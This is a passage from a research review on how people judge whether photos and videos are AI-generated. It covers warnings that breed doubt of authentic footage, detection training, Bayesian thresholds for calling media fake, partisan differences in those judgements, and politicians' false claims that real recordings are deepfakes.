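| After, if people only became more suspicious | 75% | 47% | 0.76 | −0.30 | 450 |
| After, if people became better judges | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 | 250 |

Both outcomes would look like the same ten-point improvement on a test made up only of fakes, so telling them apart requires authentic pictures too. The people who merely became more suspicious now make about 100 more mistakes per 1,000 pictures than before the lesson. Their "fake" verdicts are also weaker evidence that a picture is fake, because the likelihood ratio of those verdicts has dropped from about 1.9 to 1.6.

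Overall accuracy can't safely replace separate scores for real and fake items, because suspicion alone will raise it if most of the test items are fakes or if people started out strongly inclined to answer "real".

### Warnings and authentic videos

The best-known experiments on warnings date from 2020, when political deepfakes were still uncommon. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) showed 1,396 people a short speech in which an actor playing a politician promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version. Some people in each half also saw a warning above the video that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said.

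At the end of the survey, participants rated how far they agreed that the video was fake, from −3 to +3. The warning raised the average rating of the deepfake by 0.5 points and that of the real recording by 0.73 points. The difference could easily be chance, but if warnings sharpened judgement, we would expect the deepfake's rating to rise more. Without a warning, participants could not tell the two versions apart either.

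Viewers had very little to help them tell the deepfake from the real video. To make the deepfake, the researchers trained software on another recording of the same actor and put his own face back onto the essential-oils speech, so both versions showed the same man saying the same words. The experiment is good evidence that a warning makes people disbelieve an authentic video, but weaker evidence that warnings cannot help with cruder fakes or fakes in which someone says something out of character.

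The second experiment used a real politician, Mitt Romney. The 1,925 participants, all of whom knew he was a Republican, watched authentic footage from a 2002 debate in which he promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. That position is unusual for a Republican, so a viewer might reasonably wonder whether the clip was real.

| "This video is a deepfake" (authentic Romney clip) | No warning | Warning |
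|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | 29.9% | 24.8% |
| Neither agreed nor disagreed | 45.9% | 40.6% |
| Agreed | 24.2% | 34.6% |

Ternovski and colleagues made no deepfake of Romney, for ethical reasons, so this experiment measures false rejection but not sensitivity. It does help separate disbelief from uncertainty. Vaccari and Chadwick concluded in 2020 that political deepfakes leave people uncertain more than they deceive them. The essential-oils deepfake partly fits that conclusion, because the share of viewers who neither agreed nor disagreed rose from 32% to 39% with a warning. For the Romney clip, the undecided share fell as the warning led people to judge the clip fake.

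The warning also made viewers 14.1 percentage points less likely to mark as true a statement that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion, even though they had just watched him do so.

The placement of the warning may partly explain the size of these effects. A notice headed "WARNING" directly above a clip looks like a comment on that clip, and a participant could reasonably take it that way. Ternovski and colleagues note that people normally learn about deepfakes from the news, often long before they see a given video, and that nobody knew how quickly the effect would fade.

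In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) presented information about AI fakes separately from the news items people judged. In November 2023 they randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to three groups. One group watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake news story claiming that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. Another watched a similar video in which the same tools made art, including a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. The third watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight news items, each a headline with a picture, and said whether the event had ever happened. Four items were genuine and four were false and AI-generated.

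Sensitivity, which measures how well people told genuine news from false, was 0.12 in the group that watched nothing and 0.14 in the group that saw the disinformation video, so both groups were close to guessing. The criterion, which measures the lean towards one answer, was −0.07 in the group that watched nothing and −0.22 in the video group, which means the video group leaned further towards "fake". The odds of a "fake" answer were 16% higher after the disinformation video, which is a rise of roughly 4 percentage points in the share of "fake" answers. The increase was about the same for genuine and false news.

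That shift is less certain than the one in Ternovski and colleagues' experiments. The analysis that found it counted every answer as a separate observation, although each person gave eight, which probably overstates the precision. When Tulin and colleagues compared one criterion score per person across the three groups, the differences could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). The result for the art video fell between the other two and was not statistically distinguishable from either.

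Tulin and colleagues explain the mechanism with communication scholar Timothy Levine's truth-default theory. People ordinarily accept what they see and hear without asking whether it is true, and in everyday life they raise the question unprompted less than 10% of the time. Something has to trigger suspicion. A general warning does this without identifying which items deserve suspicion, so people doubt all of them.

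Knowing more about AI does not seem to make people more suspicious. In the Canadian experiment, people who had not heard of generative AI before had 33% higher odds of calling a news item fake than those who had. Kamali and colleagues found a similar pattern among the intelligence analysts. Before training, those who rarely used generative AI called about 40% of authentic photos fake, while daily users called about 19% fake. Each group of analysts had only about ten people, and frequent users may differ from others in many ways, so this is only a hint that hands-on experience reduces false rejection.

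### Doubt after a run of AI clips

People may also become suspicious after watching synthetic media, even when nobody has tried to fool them. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, divided 100 participants into two groups. One group first watched videos clearly disclosed as AI-generated, and the other watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched videos made by people. Those who had started with the AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later videos were authentic, less confidence in their own judgements and less social connection.

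Every video in the second half was authentic, so the experiment measures doubt about real videos, which tests of fakes leave out. But because that half contained no fakes, we can't tell whether the doubtful group had also become better at spotting them. Their doubt also isn't obviously a mistake, since someone who has just watched a run of AI clips has some reason to expect another.

In Groh and colleagues' experiment with political speeches, by contrast, participants who saw mostly fakes became less inclined to say "fake". The results may differ because Wolf and colleagues told people which clips were synthetic, while Groh and colleagues gave no feedback. Without feedback, a convincing fake looks like another authentic video, so it gives viewers no reason to raise their estimate of how common fakes are.

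Some researchers call a pervasive suspicion that any picture might be synthetic "impostor bias". Casu and colleagues tested 746 people in five versions of an experiment and report robust evidence of this bias, based on participants consistently expressing more doubt about AI-generated images than about real ones. That pattern is a sign that participants could tell the two apart, not that doubt had spread to real images. Their ability to do so was weak, with accuracy between 47.0% and 55.5% across the five versions. The study is more informative about "automation bias", the tendency to defer to a machine, because participants often changed their answers after seeing an algorithm's suggestion.

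### Whether lessons can avoid the problem

Watching for fakes doesn't always bias people towards answering "fake". Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* describes a study in which people who knew that some pictures were synthetic correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the real photographs. Those rates give a sensitivity of about 1.35 and a criterion of −0.03, which means almost no bias towards either answer. The people who judged evidence photos and portraits in the experiments above were also near neutral.

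Lessons in spotting fakes are harder to assess because many experiments leave out authentic items or combine them with fakes in a single score. *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation* (Zhang, Kim and Scott, 2025) tested inoculation, which exposes people in advance to a weakened form of a deception and explains how it works. Inoculated participants found a political deepfake less credible than other participants did. But no participant saw an authentic video, so the result could also mean that inoculation made people distrust political videos in general.

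*Psychological inoculation against deepfakes* comes closer. Its 297 participants classified ten videos as real or deepfaked, and the inoculated group scored 0.625 standard deviations higher. The published interval, 0.61 to 1.32, is not centred on that figure and would make more sense as a gain in the number of videos judged correctly, about one more in ten. Suspicion alone could produce a gain that large if most of the videos were deepfakes, but could hardly do so if about half were authentic.

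The best-designed comparison scored the two kinds of picture separately. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, recruited 1,200 Americans and gave five groups a short lesson each, with a sixth group as a control:

- written hints about typical faults, such as merged fingers and inaccurate shadows;
- the same hints with example pictures;
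- a game in which players had 30 seconds to click on the fault in each picture;
- ten practice pictures, with the right answer after each guess;
- a paragraph on how image generators work.

Participants then judged ten deepfakes and five real images. The lessons raised accuracy on deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points, and Geissler and colleagues report that trust in real images did not change.

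Their test could have missed a modest loss, though. With about 200 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of 0.32 standard deviations or more. Each person judged just five authentic pictures, which makes individual scores noisy. If people got about 70% of those pictures right, 0.32 standard deviations would be at least 6 or 7 percentage points. Chen and colleagues' training lowered accuracy on real faces by 5 points, and this test could have missed a drop of that size.

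Kamali and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, describe two further experiments that taught people the typical flaws of synthetic faces, one with online workers and one with super-recognisers. In both, the training improved detection of fakes but lowered accuracy on real faces. In a third experiment, a written checklist without examples or feedback did not help significantly.

Practice in which people see the correct answers looks more promising. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, had 192 people judge equal numbers of real and AI-generated images, some degraded by repeated sharing online or by printing and rephotographing. Accuracy fell on the degraded images but improved significantly after participants studied a few examples. The analysts' course, which included some flawed but authentic photos, is the clearest example of training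 that did not lead people to reject more authentic images. Training that uses only fakes teaches people to distrust features that many authentic images also have.

Tips for spotting fakes by their flaws also go out of date. People who look for merged fingers will catch fewer fakes as image generators stop making this mistake, but they may still reject a real photo of an awkwardly posed hand.

### How much doubt is warranted

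Believing photos and videos less can be reasonable. Someone who assumed that one political video in a thousand was fabricated, and then learned that it was one in twenty, should believe every such video a little less, even if they can't tell which ones are fake. The doubt is excessive when it exceeds the true share of fakes, or when it leads to a worse decision than trust would have.

The decision can be worked out from the odds. Rejecting an item is the better choice when the expected harm of accepting it (the chance that it is fabricated, times the cost of a false acceptance) exceeds the expected harm of rejecting it (the chance that it is authentic, times the cost of a false rejection). Applying Bayes' rule and rearranging gives a threshold. Call an item fake only if

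likelihood ratio > (share authentic ÷ share fabricated) × (cost of false rejection ÷ cost of false acceptance)

A ratio above 1 here points towards fabrication.

| Share of items that are fabricated | Both errors equally costly | False rejection five times as costly | False acceptance five times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 495 | 20 |
| 10% | 9 | 45 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

When Tan and colleagues tested people on evidence photos, a "fake" verdict had a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, meaning that people were about 1.8 times as likely to call a photo fake if it was fake than if it was real. If 10% of photos are fake and both kinds of error are equally bad, the ratio would need to be 9 to justify treating a photo as fake. Four "fake" verdicts would be enough if they were independent, since their combined ratio would be more than 10. But people viewing the same photo tend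 to be misled by the same details, such as a creased receipt, so four matching verdicts are much weaker evidence than four independent ones.

A verdict of "real" from the same people had a ratio of about 0.54. An untrained viewer's verdict should therefore affect the decision only when the threshold is between 0.54 and 1.8. Whatever the viewer says, the best policy is to accept the picture if the threshold is above that range and reject it if the threshold is below. If accepting a fake is as bad as rejecting a real picture, the verdict should change the outcome only when between about 35% and 65% of the pictures are fake.

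These figures are averages over every "fake" verdict, including hesitant ones. A glaring fault, such as a sixth finger or a reflection that shows a different person, can have a ratio far above 9. Better judges can also act on appearance more often, but still not very often. Suppose people with a sensitivity of 1.35, like those in the Kellogg study, judge pictures of which 10% are fake, and both kinds of error are equally bad. In the standard signal detection model, their best criterion is about +1.6, a very strong lean towards "real". With that criterion, they would call only 17% of the fakes and 1% of the authentic pictures fake, and make about 93 errors per 1,000 pictures. They would make about 258 with their actual near-neutral criterion, and 100 if they accepted every picture as real.

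A neutral criterion seems balanced in a laboratory where half the pictures are fake, but it makes people far too suspicious of most of what they see in everyday life.

How much evidence someone should need before calling a video fake can depend as much on the harm a mistake would do as on base rates. Ternovski and colleagues recount the case of a Pennsylvania woman whom police accused of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping. The officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye". Video experts later found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the footage. When calling a video fake amounts to calling someone a criminal, wrongly rejecting a real video does serious harm, so the evidence that it is fake should be correspondingly strong.

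Kamali and colleagues describe a December 2025 case of the opposite error, treating a fake as real. After a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, halted trains until inspectors had checked the bridge, and 32 services ran late. The picture fooled the company, in a sense, but stopping the trains was sensible even if its staff strongly suspected a fake. Suppose that 99% of such pictures were fake, but that ignoring a real one would do 1,000 times as much harm as a needless inspection. To justify dismissing the picture, the company would still need evidence about 10 times as likely to appear if the picture were fake as if it were real.

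Network Rail also had the option of checking, which the formula leaves out. When checking is possible, even a weak suspicion can be useful. A hypothetical insurer would lose $1,000 on each fraudulent claim, 10% of the photos it receives are fake, and an inquiry always reveals whether a photo is fake. A photo that looks fake to an untrained employee has about a 17% chance of being fake, so an inquiry is worth up to $170. A photo that looks real has about a 6% chance of being fake, so an inquiry is worth less than $60. If an inquiry costs $100, the employee's impression is good enough to decide which claims to investigate, though far too unreliable to decide which to refuse.

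### What constant suspicion costs

Checking pictures takes effort, and most people see too many to check them all. Cindy Shen, who studies online misinformation at UC Davis, argues that "seeing is believing" used to be a good rule because it saved people from questioning every image. She considers default scepticism inefficient because it leaves individuals to deal with a problem that platforms and governments are better placed to reduce. She compares false content to pollution in a reservoir, where a few people can spoil the water for everyone.

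The quickest answers in the evidence-photo test took about 12 seconds each. At that pace, someone who scrutinised 100 pictures would need 20 minutes and would still wrongly reject about a third of the authentic ones.

Some of the harm is emotional. Most of the Canadians who watched the disinformation video said that it had scared them and that they did not know "what to believe anymore". Doubt also harms public life, because people who reject authentic footage miss out on true information. The viewers who doubted the Romney clip learned less about his record than it could have taught them.

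### Whether distrust has risen

It is harder to establish that people in general trust pictures less than they used to. Tests from different years suggest that they may. Kim and Kim note that participants in several earlier studies tended to accept material as authentic, while those in the recent portrait and evidence-photo tests showed almost no bias either way. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), viewers judged 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips without knowing how many were synthetic, and they tended to answer "AI", particularly for scenes of the natural environment. But these tests used different pictures and different people, and some made participants more wary than others. Any of these differences could shift people's tendency to answer "real" or "AI" as much as a real change in public attitudes would.

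A test repeated by the same organisation is better evidence of whether distrust is growing, provided that it scores real images separately. Conjointly's *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* reports the third round of such a test, after rounds in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, participants correctly identified 49% of the real images and 52% of the AI images, so they called about half of each kind fake. Better generators alone could lower the score on AI images from one round to the next, so evidence of growing distrust would have to come from a falling score on comparable real images.

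People were already rejecting real videos at high rates in 2020, before most had seen a political deepfake. That year, 24% of the participants who received no warning agreed that the authentic Romney clip was a deepfake.

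## How party loyalty affects what people call fake

Partisan asymmetry means judging the same kind of evidence, such as a recording, differently depending on which party it hurts. People use the phrase for two claims. One is that supporters of every party are quicker to doubt evidence against their own side. The other is that supporters of one party do this more than supporters of its rival. Experiments strongly support the first claim, but the evidence for the second is weak and inconsistent.

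### An invented scandal and eight news clips

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) ran the fullest test with video in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. Their two experiments, in autumn 2020, used the same nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans.

In the first, participants scrolled through an imitation social media feed of real stories about that year's Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, one of the candidates, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written headline or an openly comedic skit. A professional impersonator performed the damaging remarks attributed to her. Other feeds contained a real attack ad or no extra item.

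A fabricated scandal deceived 42% of participants as video, 44% as audio and 42% as text, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video was not measurably more convincing than a headline alone, which suggests that people were mostly judging whether the story was plausible. In an earlier draft of the paper, which Nieman Lab quotes, 30% believed the scandal when it was presented as an obviously fake skit, compared with 47% for the deepfake. Republicans in that draft were more likely than Democrats to believe the scandal, and within each party the format made little difference.

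In the second experiment, participants tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. Plausibility mattered here too. Only 21% spotted a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about a tax plan, while 89% spotted one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation.

The parties disagreed most about authentic clips:

| Authentic clip | Democrats who judged it authentic | Republicans who judged it authentic |
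|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama, in leaked footage, hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president | 20% | 50% |
| Trump urging Americans to take precautions against COVID-19 | 58% | 81% |
| Trump getting the name of Apple's chief executive wrong | 87% | 51% |

The figures in the last row come from the draft, whose numbers for the other two clips differ from the published ones by up to 8 percentage points. Democrats doubted a clip that embarrassed Obama, and Republicans doubted one that embarrassed Trump. Democrats also doubted a clip that made Trump look responsible, so people can doubt good news about an opponent as well as bad news about an ally. The draft reports almost no difference between the parties on the deepfakes.

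Barari and colleagues explain the gap as motivated reasoning, which Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, define as being more likely to reach conclusions that one wants to reach. But motivated reasoning alone should also have made people doubt deepfakes that hurt their own side. Familiarity fits the pattern better in one respect, because it could divide the parties on authentic clips but not on deepfakes. The authentic clips had all been in the news, and a Republican may have seen the Obama footage many times on programmes that few Democrats watch. The deepfakes showed events that had never happened, so neither party's supporters could remember them from the news. Barari and colleagues respond in their draft that outlets on both the left and the right had covered the events in the authentic clips, but not necessarily equally often.

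Nieman Lab suggests another possibility, that some partisans answered "fake" when they meant "unfair". A Democrat might accept that Trump urged caution about COVID-19 in one speech, but think the speech badly misrepresents his record. If they answered "fake" for that reason, they would seem to be wrong about whether the recording was authentic, when they were objecting to the impression it gives.

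### Headlines that suit the reader

Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues (2024), in *When politics trumps truth*, measured the effects of politics and truth on the same scale. Dolan (2024) reports in *Troubling study shows "politics can trump truth" to a surprising degree* that about 1,800 Americans took part in January and February 2020. Each saw eight headlines about Trump mixed with eight unrelated ones. Four of the Trump headlines were flattering and four were damaging, and each group had two true headlines and two invented ones. Participants rated how likely each story was to be true, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

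The researchers explored their ideas on one part of the sample and then tested them on the rest. Their statistical model for the second part implies these average ratings among Trump's supporters and opponents:

| | Suits the reader's side | Hurts the reader's side | Gap due to politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| True headline | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Invented headline | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

People believed invented headlines that suited their politics more than true headlines that did not. On average, political fit raised belief by 1.17 points, while truth raised it by 0.51. The researchers estimated that the effect of politics was 2.2 times that of truth when measured in scale points, and 1.4 times when each effect was divided by how much it varied from person to person.

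Politics changed people's willingness to believe headlines far more than their ability to tell real ones from fake. The results in the supplement to Schwalbe and colleagues' paper give a criterion of about +0.37 for headlines that suited the reader's politics and −0.33 for headlines that did not. With "fake" as the signal, a higher criterion means more reluctance to call a headline fake. Sensitivity was low in both cases, at about 0.39 and 0.29 respectively. These figures are rough because each person saw only two headlines of each kind.

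The political gap was slightly larger for true headlines than for invented ones, so party loyalty seems to have made people reject unwelcome truths slightly more than it made them believe convenient falsehoods. The results of Barari and colleagues' video experiment also suggest this. But nine of the twelve invented headlines in the pool concerned Trump's character, while all the true ones concerned his performance as president, and a few of the invented ones were outlandish enough for many people on both sides to reject. Either difference could have narrowed the gap for invented headlines. The headline experiment also tested belief in written claims, not judgments about whether a recording is authentic.

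People who scored high on a test of reflective thinking were no less partisan than low scorers. Their criterion shifted by about 0.81 between welcome and unwelcome headlines, compared with 0.60 for low scorers. Schwalbe and colleagues interpret this as support for "motivated reflection", in which people use their reasoning ability to defend their side. Reflective people may instead hold more definite views about a politician and apply them more consistently.

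### Whether one side does it more

A gap between the parties in how many people believe a single clip cannot show which party is biased. Half of Republicans and a fifth of Democrats believed the Obama footage. Republicans might have been too ready to believe it, or Democrats too reluctant, or both. Comparing gaps across clips does not help much either, because a leaked conversation with a foreign leader and a slip of the tongue are not equally damaging or surprising.

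Schwalbe and colleagues had a better basis for comparison because they checked their headlines on people with no strong view of Trump, who gave the flattering headlines an average rating of 2.51 and the damaging ones 2.52. The researchers then measured how much higher each side rated convenient false headlines than inconvenient true ones. In the main test, that bias was 0.46 standard deviations among both Trump's supporters and his opponents. In the exploratory part of the sample, it was 0.37 among supporters and 0.52 among opponents, but the margins of error overlap.

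The paper nevertheless reports some evidence of a stronger bias among Trump's supporters. Part of this evidence comes from comparing supporters and opponents whose feelings about Trump were equally strong. When those feelings were moderate or strong, supporters tended to score higher on measures of bias and one-sided news habits, though not on every measure. Because every political headline was about Trump, the experiment cannot show whether Republicans and Democrats would differ in the same way when judging headlines about anyone else.

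Skill at spotting deepfakes is separate from bias, and neither conservatives nor liberals are consistently better at it. *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination* compares the two in several American groups. Among adults in general, conservatives were about 15 percentage points less likely than liberals to identify a video correctly. They were 10 points less likely among school principals, but 13 points more likely among teachers.

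Unequal doubt could also be partly justified if one side shared more fakes. Livernoche (2025) found that the share of deepfakes in posts about Canada's 2025 election varied with political leaning, though deepfakes drew fewer views than real images and had a modest impact overall. Such differences would justify only a small gap in trust. If 10% of one side's pictures and 5% of the other's were fabricated, a calibrated viewer would trust them 90% and 95% of the time, a gap of 5 points. The gap between the parties on the Obama clip was 30 points.

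### How unbiased people can reach opposite verdicts

Two people who disagree about a politician can also disagree about whether a clip of her is real without either of them reasoning badly. Suppose a leaked video shows a senator promising a favour to a donor. Before seeing it, an opponent thinks there is a 40% chance she made such a promise, and a supporter thinks there is a 10% chance. For simplicity, assume the video is authentic if she made the promise and fabricated if she did not.

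Both viewers apply Bayes' rule correctly and agree on the video's likelihood ratio.

| Viewer | Belief before the video | Belief after, if the ratio is 50 | Belief after, if the ratio is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | 40% | 97% | 73% |
| Supporter | 10% | 85% | 31% |

Both conclude that the video is authentic when faking is hard and the ratio is 50, but when faking is easy and the ratio is 4, the opponent calls it authentic and the supporter calls it fake. Easy fabrication can therefore divide the parties over a recording even if nobody becomes more biased, because people rely more on their prior beliefs when the evidence is weaker.

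A biased supporter could give the same answer. Suppose this person initially thinks there is a 25% chance that the senator made the promise, but dislikes what the video shows and treats it as if its ratio were only 1.33. This person also ends at 31%, so the two supporters would look the same in a survey that records only the final verdict.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the usual experimental designs often undermine causal conclusions for this kind of reason. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* likewise treats it as unclear whether partisan bias comes from motivation or from making the best use of prior knowledge. The gaps that Barari and colleagues and Schwalbe and colleagues found are real under either explanation, but neither experiment shows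 which is right.

Asking people for their beliefs both before and after they see the evidence would help, as would showing them more evidence. If a second, independent video with the same ratio of 4 appeared, the unbiased supporter's belief would rise from 31% to 64%, changing their verdict. The biased supporter, still treating each video as having a ratio of 1.33, would reach only 37%.

Even that test has a weakness, because a supporter who sincerely thinks the senator's enemies forge a lot of videos would also give any given video little weight. That belief might be mistaken, or might come from years of wishful thinking, but acting on it here would not be motivated reasoning.

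### Separating motive from knowledge

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by assigning people to sides at random. The groups should then have the same knowledge on average, unlike Republicans and Democrats, who arrive at an experiment knowing different things.

In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) randomly assigned identities to 1,411 American adults across two experiments. Participants needed less persuading to accept information that favoured their assigned identity than information that counted against it, although the groups did not differ in prior knowledge. This is the best evidence that loyalty itself changes what people accept.

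The experiment does not show how much of the gap between real parties comes from loyalty. An identity held for a few minutes probably matters less than one held for decades, so loyalty could have a larger effect outside the laboratory. Differences in knowledge are also larger outside the laboratory. Loyalty and knowledge probably both contribute to the Obama result, but nobody has measured the share due to each.

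Showing members of both parties the same news could reduce differences in belief that come from what they know, but would do less to reduce differences that come from loyalty. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, Hubeny notes that few effective interventions address motivation.

*The Fake News Effect* (2020) describes another way to isolate motivation, using people's existing political beliefs. Participants first give their median estimate of a politically charged number, such as a crime rate. The median is the figure they think the true number is equally likely to be above or below. They then receive a message that the true number is above or below their estimate, and judge whether its source is reliable.

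If the source either always tells the truth or always lies, then by the participant's own reckoning a truthful source and a lying one are each 50% likely to answer "above". The message therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence about the source, and an unbiased person should trust the source equally whichever answer it gives. If people trust it more when the answer suits their party, different starting beliefs cannot be the reason. The design also rules out some other errors that could look like motivated reasoning, such as overweighting existing beliefs.

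Researchers should be able to adapt these methods to recordings by randomly assigning people to support one of two invented candidates, then showing them authentic and fabricated clips that would damage each candidate equally. Nobody would recognise the clips or know anything about the candidates' past, so a difference in the criterion between the two candidates would be due to loyalty. A difference in sensitivity would show that loyalty also affects how well people examine the evidence.

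Paying participants for correct answers would improve such a test. A supporter may privately suspect that a damaging clip is authentic but call it fake because saying so feels disloyal, and in an ordinary survey they lose no money by giving that answer.

### Newer videos and other countries

The clips that Barari and colleagues used are now more than six years old, and the newest American experiment with video does not directly repeat their test. In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) showed 632 people one video each, either real or AI-generated, that argued for or against a fictional housing measure. Afterwards they told participants that the video might be synthetic and asked whether they thought it was.

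Only 16.4% of those who had watched a deepfake identified it as one. The rate was between 15% and 19% for Democrats, Republicans and independents, which fits the earlier finding that the parties do about equally well on deepfakes. The result shows that party membership alone gives people little advantage in spotting fakes. But Amacher and colleagues chose a subject to avoid arousing strong feelings, and the videos did not damage either party, so we still don't know how supporters would respond to a modern deepfake of their own candidate.

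An Italian experiment did pay people to be accurate, though it used written news. Manghi, in *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, asked 76 people at a university laboratory in Rome to classify each of 30 short items as true or false. One randomly chosen answer from each of three rounds earned €5 if correct. Participants earned €15.20 on average, including a fixed €3, which implies that they were right about 81% of the time. Answering "true" every time would have been right 70% of the time.

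Even with money at stake, people were more likely to accept false news that agreed with their views on the issue and to reject true news that disagreed with them. Partisan answers are therefore not just a way to show loyalty at no cost. Manghi points out that people may instead interpret ambiguous items based on what they already believe, or examine unwelcome items more closely.

In the last round, each item came with an AI system's estimate of the probability that it was true. People rejected more true items than before, and their mistakes matched their politics more closely. The mention of AI may have given them a reason to doubt news they already disliked. But everyone completed the rounds in the same order and the news items differed between rounds, so the AI estimates may not have caused the change.

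A study from Sudan's civil war is less controlled but concerns a real deepfake. In March 2024 the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould posted a recording in which the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, appeared to discuss an attack on civilians. Investigators found that AI had generated it. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2026) classified 106 of the most-liked comments on the post. Of these, 82% expressed distrust of the recording or the story around it, and 9% expressed trust.

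Few commenters gave a technical reason. Distrust of the source made up 37% of the reasons Mohamed identified in the distrustful comments, and the use of AI made up about 10%. Another 16% came from people who accepted the recording but disputed Gould's account of it. One argued that the army had good reason to occupy the buildings. Loyal supporters can therefore defend their side without calling anything fake, and tests of authenticity would not detect this.

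Mohamed attributes much of the distrust to motivated reasoning. But doubting a recording because a hostile source posted it can also be reasonable, since such a source may be more willing to share a fake. The comments are not enough to distinguish these explanations, partly because Mohamed's labels combine distrust of the recording with distrust of the caption. Commenters did not believe every claim of AI fakery. When a Sudanese politician falsely said that AI had produced an embarrassing recording of him, 91% of the 105 comments that Mohamed classified expressed distrust of his statement.

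## What happens when the accused says the recording is fake

Few of those Sudanese commenters believed the politician who blamed AI for an embarrassing recording. If they had, he would have gained what the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend" in 2019, the benefit of falsely calling authentic evidence fabricated. A liar can gain this benefit without making a fake, because the audience only needs to know that somebody could have made one.

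A denial can also help the accused without convincing anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) notes that in a criminal trial it can delay proceedings and force an expensive dispute between experts. For a politician, though, the main benefit is public support.

### Two ways a denial might work

The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno propose two ways to gain the dividend. One is to raise uncertainty about what is real. When photographs showed police violence in Catalonia in 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said he had seen fake photos and urged patience. The other is to rally supporters against an enemy. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, accused his opponents of releasing "phony" recordings to spoil a Martin Luther King Day ceremony, although experts had confirmed that the tapes of him making derogatory remarks were authentic.

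The researchers expected appeals to uncertainty to work best on people without strong party loyalties, and attacks on opponents to work best on the politician's own side.

### Five experiments with real scandals

Schiff and colleagues tested both strategies on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022 (summarized in De Kleer 2024, *Cry “Fake News” and Gain Support*). Each participant read about or watched a real politician making an insensitive or embarrassing remark. The politicians were two Democrats and two Republicans, none of them still active in politics. Some participants then saw a reply that the researchers had written. In one version, as EGAP's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* paraphrases it, the politician complained that nobody can know what is true with so much misinformation around. In the other, the politician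 blamed opponents who would say anything to cause harm.

In the first experiment, 44% of the people who read a text report and saw no reply said they would not support the politician. Among those who also read a claim of misinformation, between 32% and 34% said this.

Two of the experiments included video as well as text. The table gives the gain in support over silence, in standard deviations.

| | Text, uncertainty | Text, rallying | Video, uncertainty | Video, rallying |
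|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 | no clear gain | no clear gain |
| November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 | no clear gain | 0.14 |

A false denial helped politicians against a written report, but in three of four tests it did little against video. The wording of the denials may explain part of the difference. Politicians in the text condition denied a story, while those in the video condition alleged that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a more specific and perhaps less plausible claim.

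The drop in opposition did not always turn into active support. *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”* reports how readers of text reports responded in November 2022. Among independents, opposition fell from 58% to about 46% after either kind of denial, but support rose only from 11% to 13% or 14%. Most of the shift was to neutral. Support rose more among members of the politician's own party, from 23% when the politician kept silent to 40% after the appeal to uncertainty and 36% after the attack on opponents. Among people from the rival party, the shift was mostly from strong to milder opposition.

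Both strategies thus had some effect on all three groups, which gives little support to the idea that each works through a different audience.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from disbelief. Three of the experiments found no measurable effect on belief in the scandal. The last one used a plainer question, whether the politician had really said the words, and 44% of those who saw no reply thought so, compared with about 35% of those who saw a denial. Trust in the media didn't change relative to silence in any of the four experiments that made the comparison. It was already low. Between 23% and 33% of the people who saw no reply said they trusted the media.

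The remaining experiment compared three replies to a text report. Claiming misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising. It also earned slightly more than a denial that didn't mention misinformation, but that difference could easily be chance. This matters for Chesney and Citron's theory because politicians denied accusations long before deepfakes. Some or all of the dividend in these experiments may be the usual benefit of denying an accusation.

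One experiment added a fact-check that rejected the politician's denial and confirmed the story. With the fact-check, support was no higher than if the politician had said nothing. But even without it, the denial raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations, a gain at the edge of statistical significance and about half the average for that strategy. The result is therefore weak evidence that a fact-check would cancel a larger gain.

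### A German experiment with video

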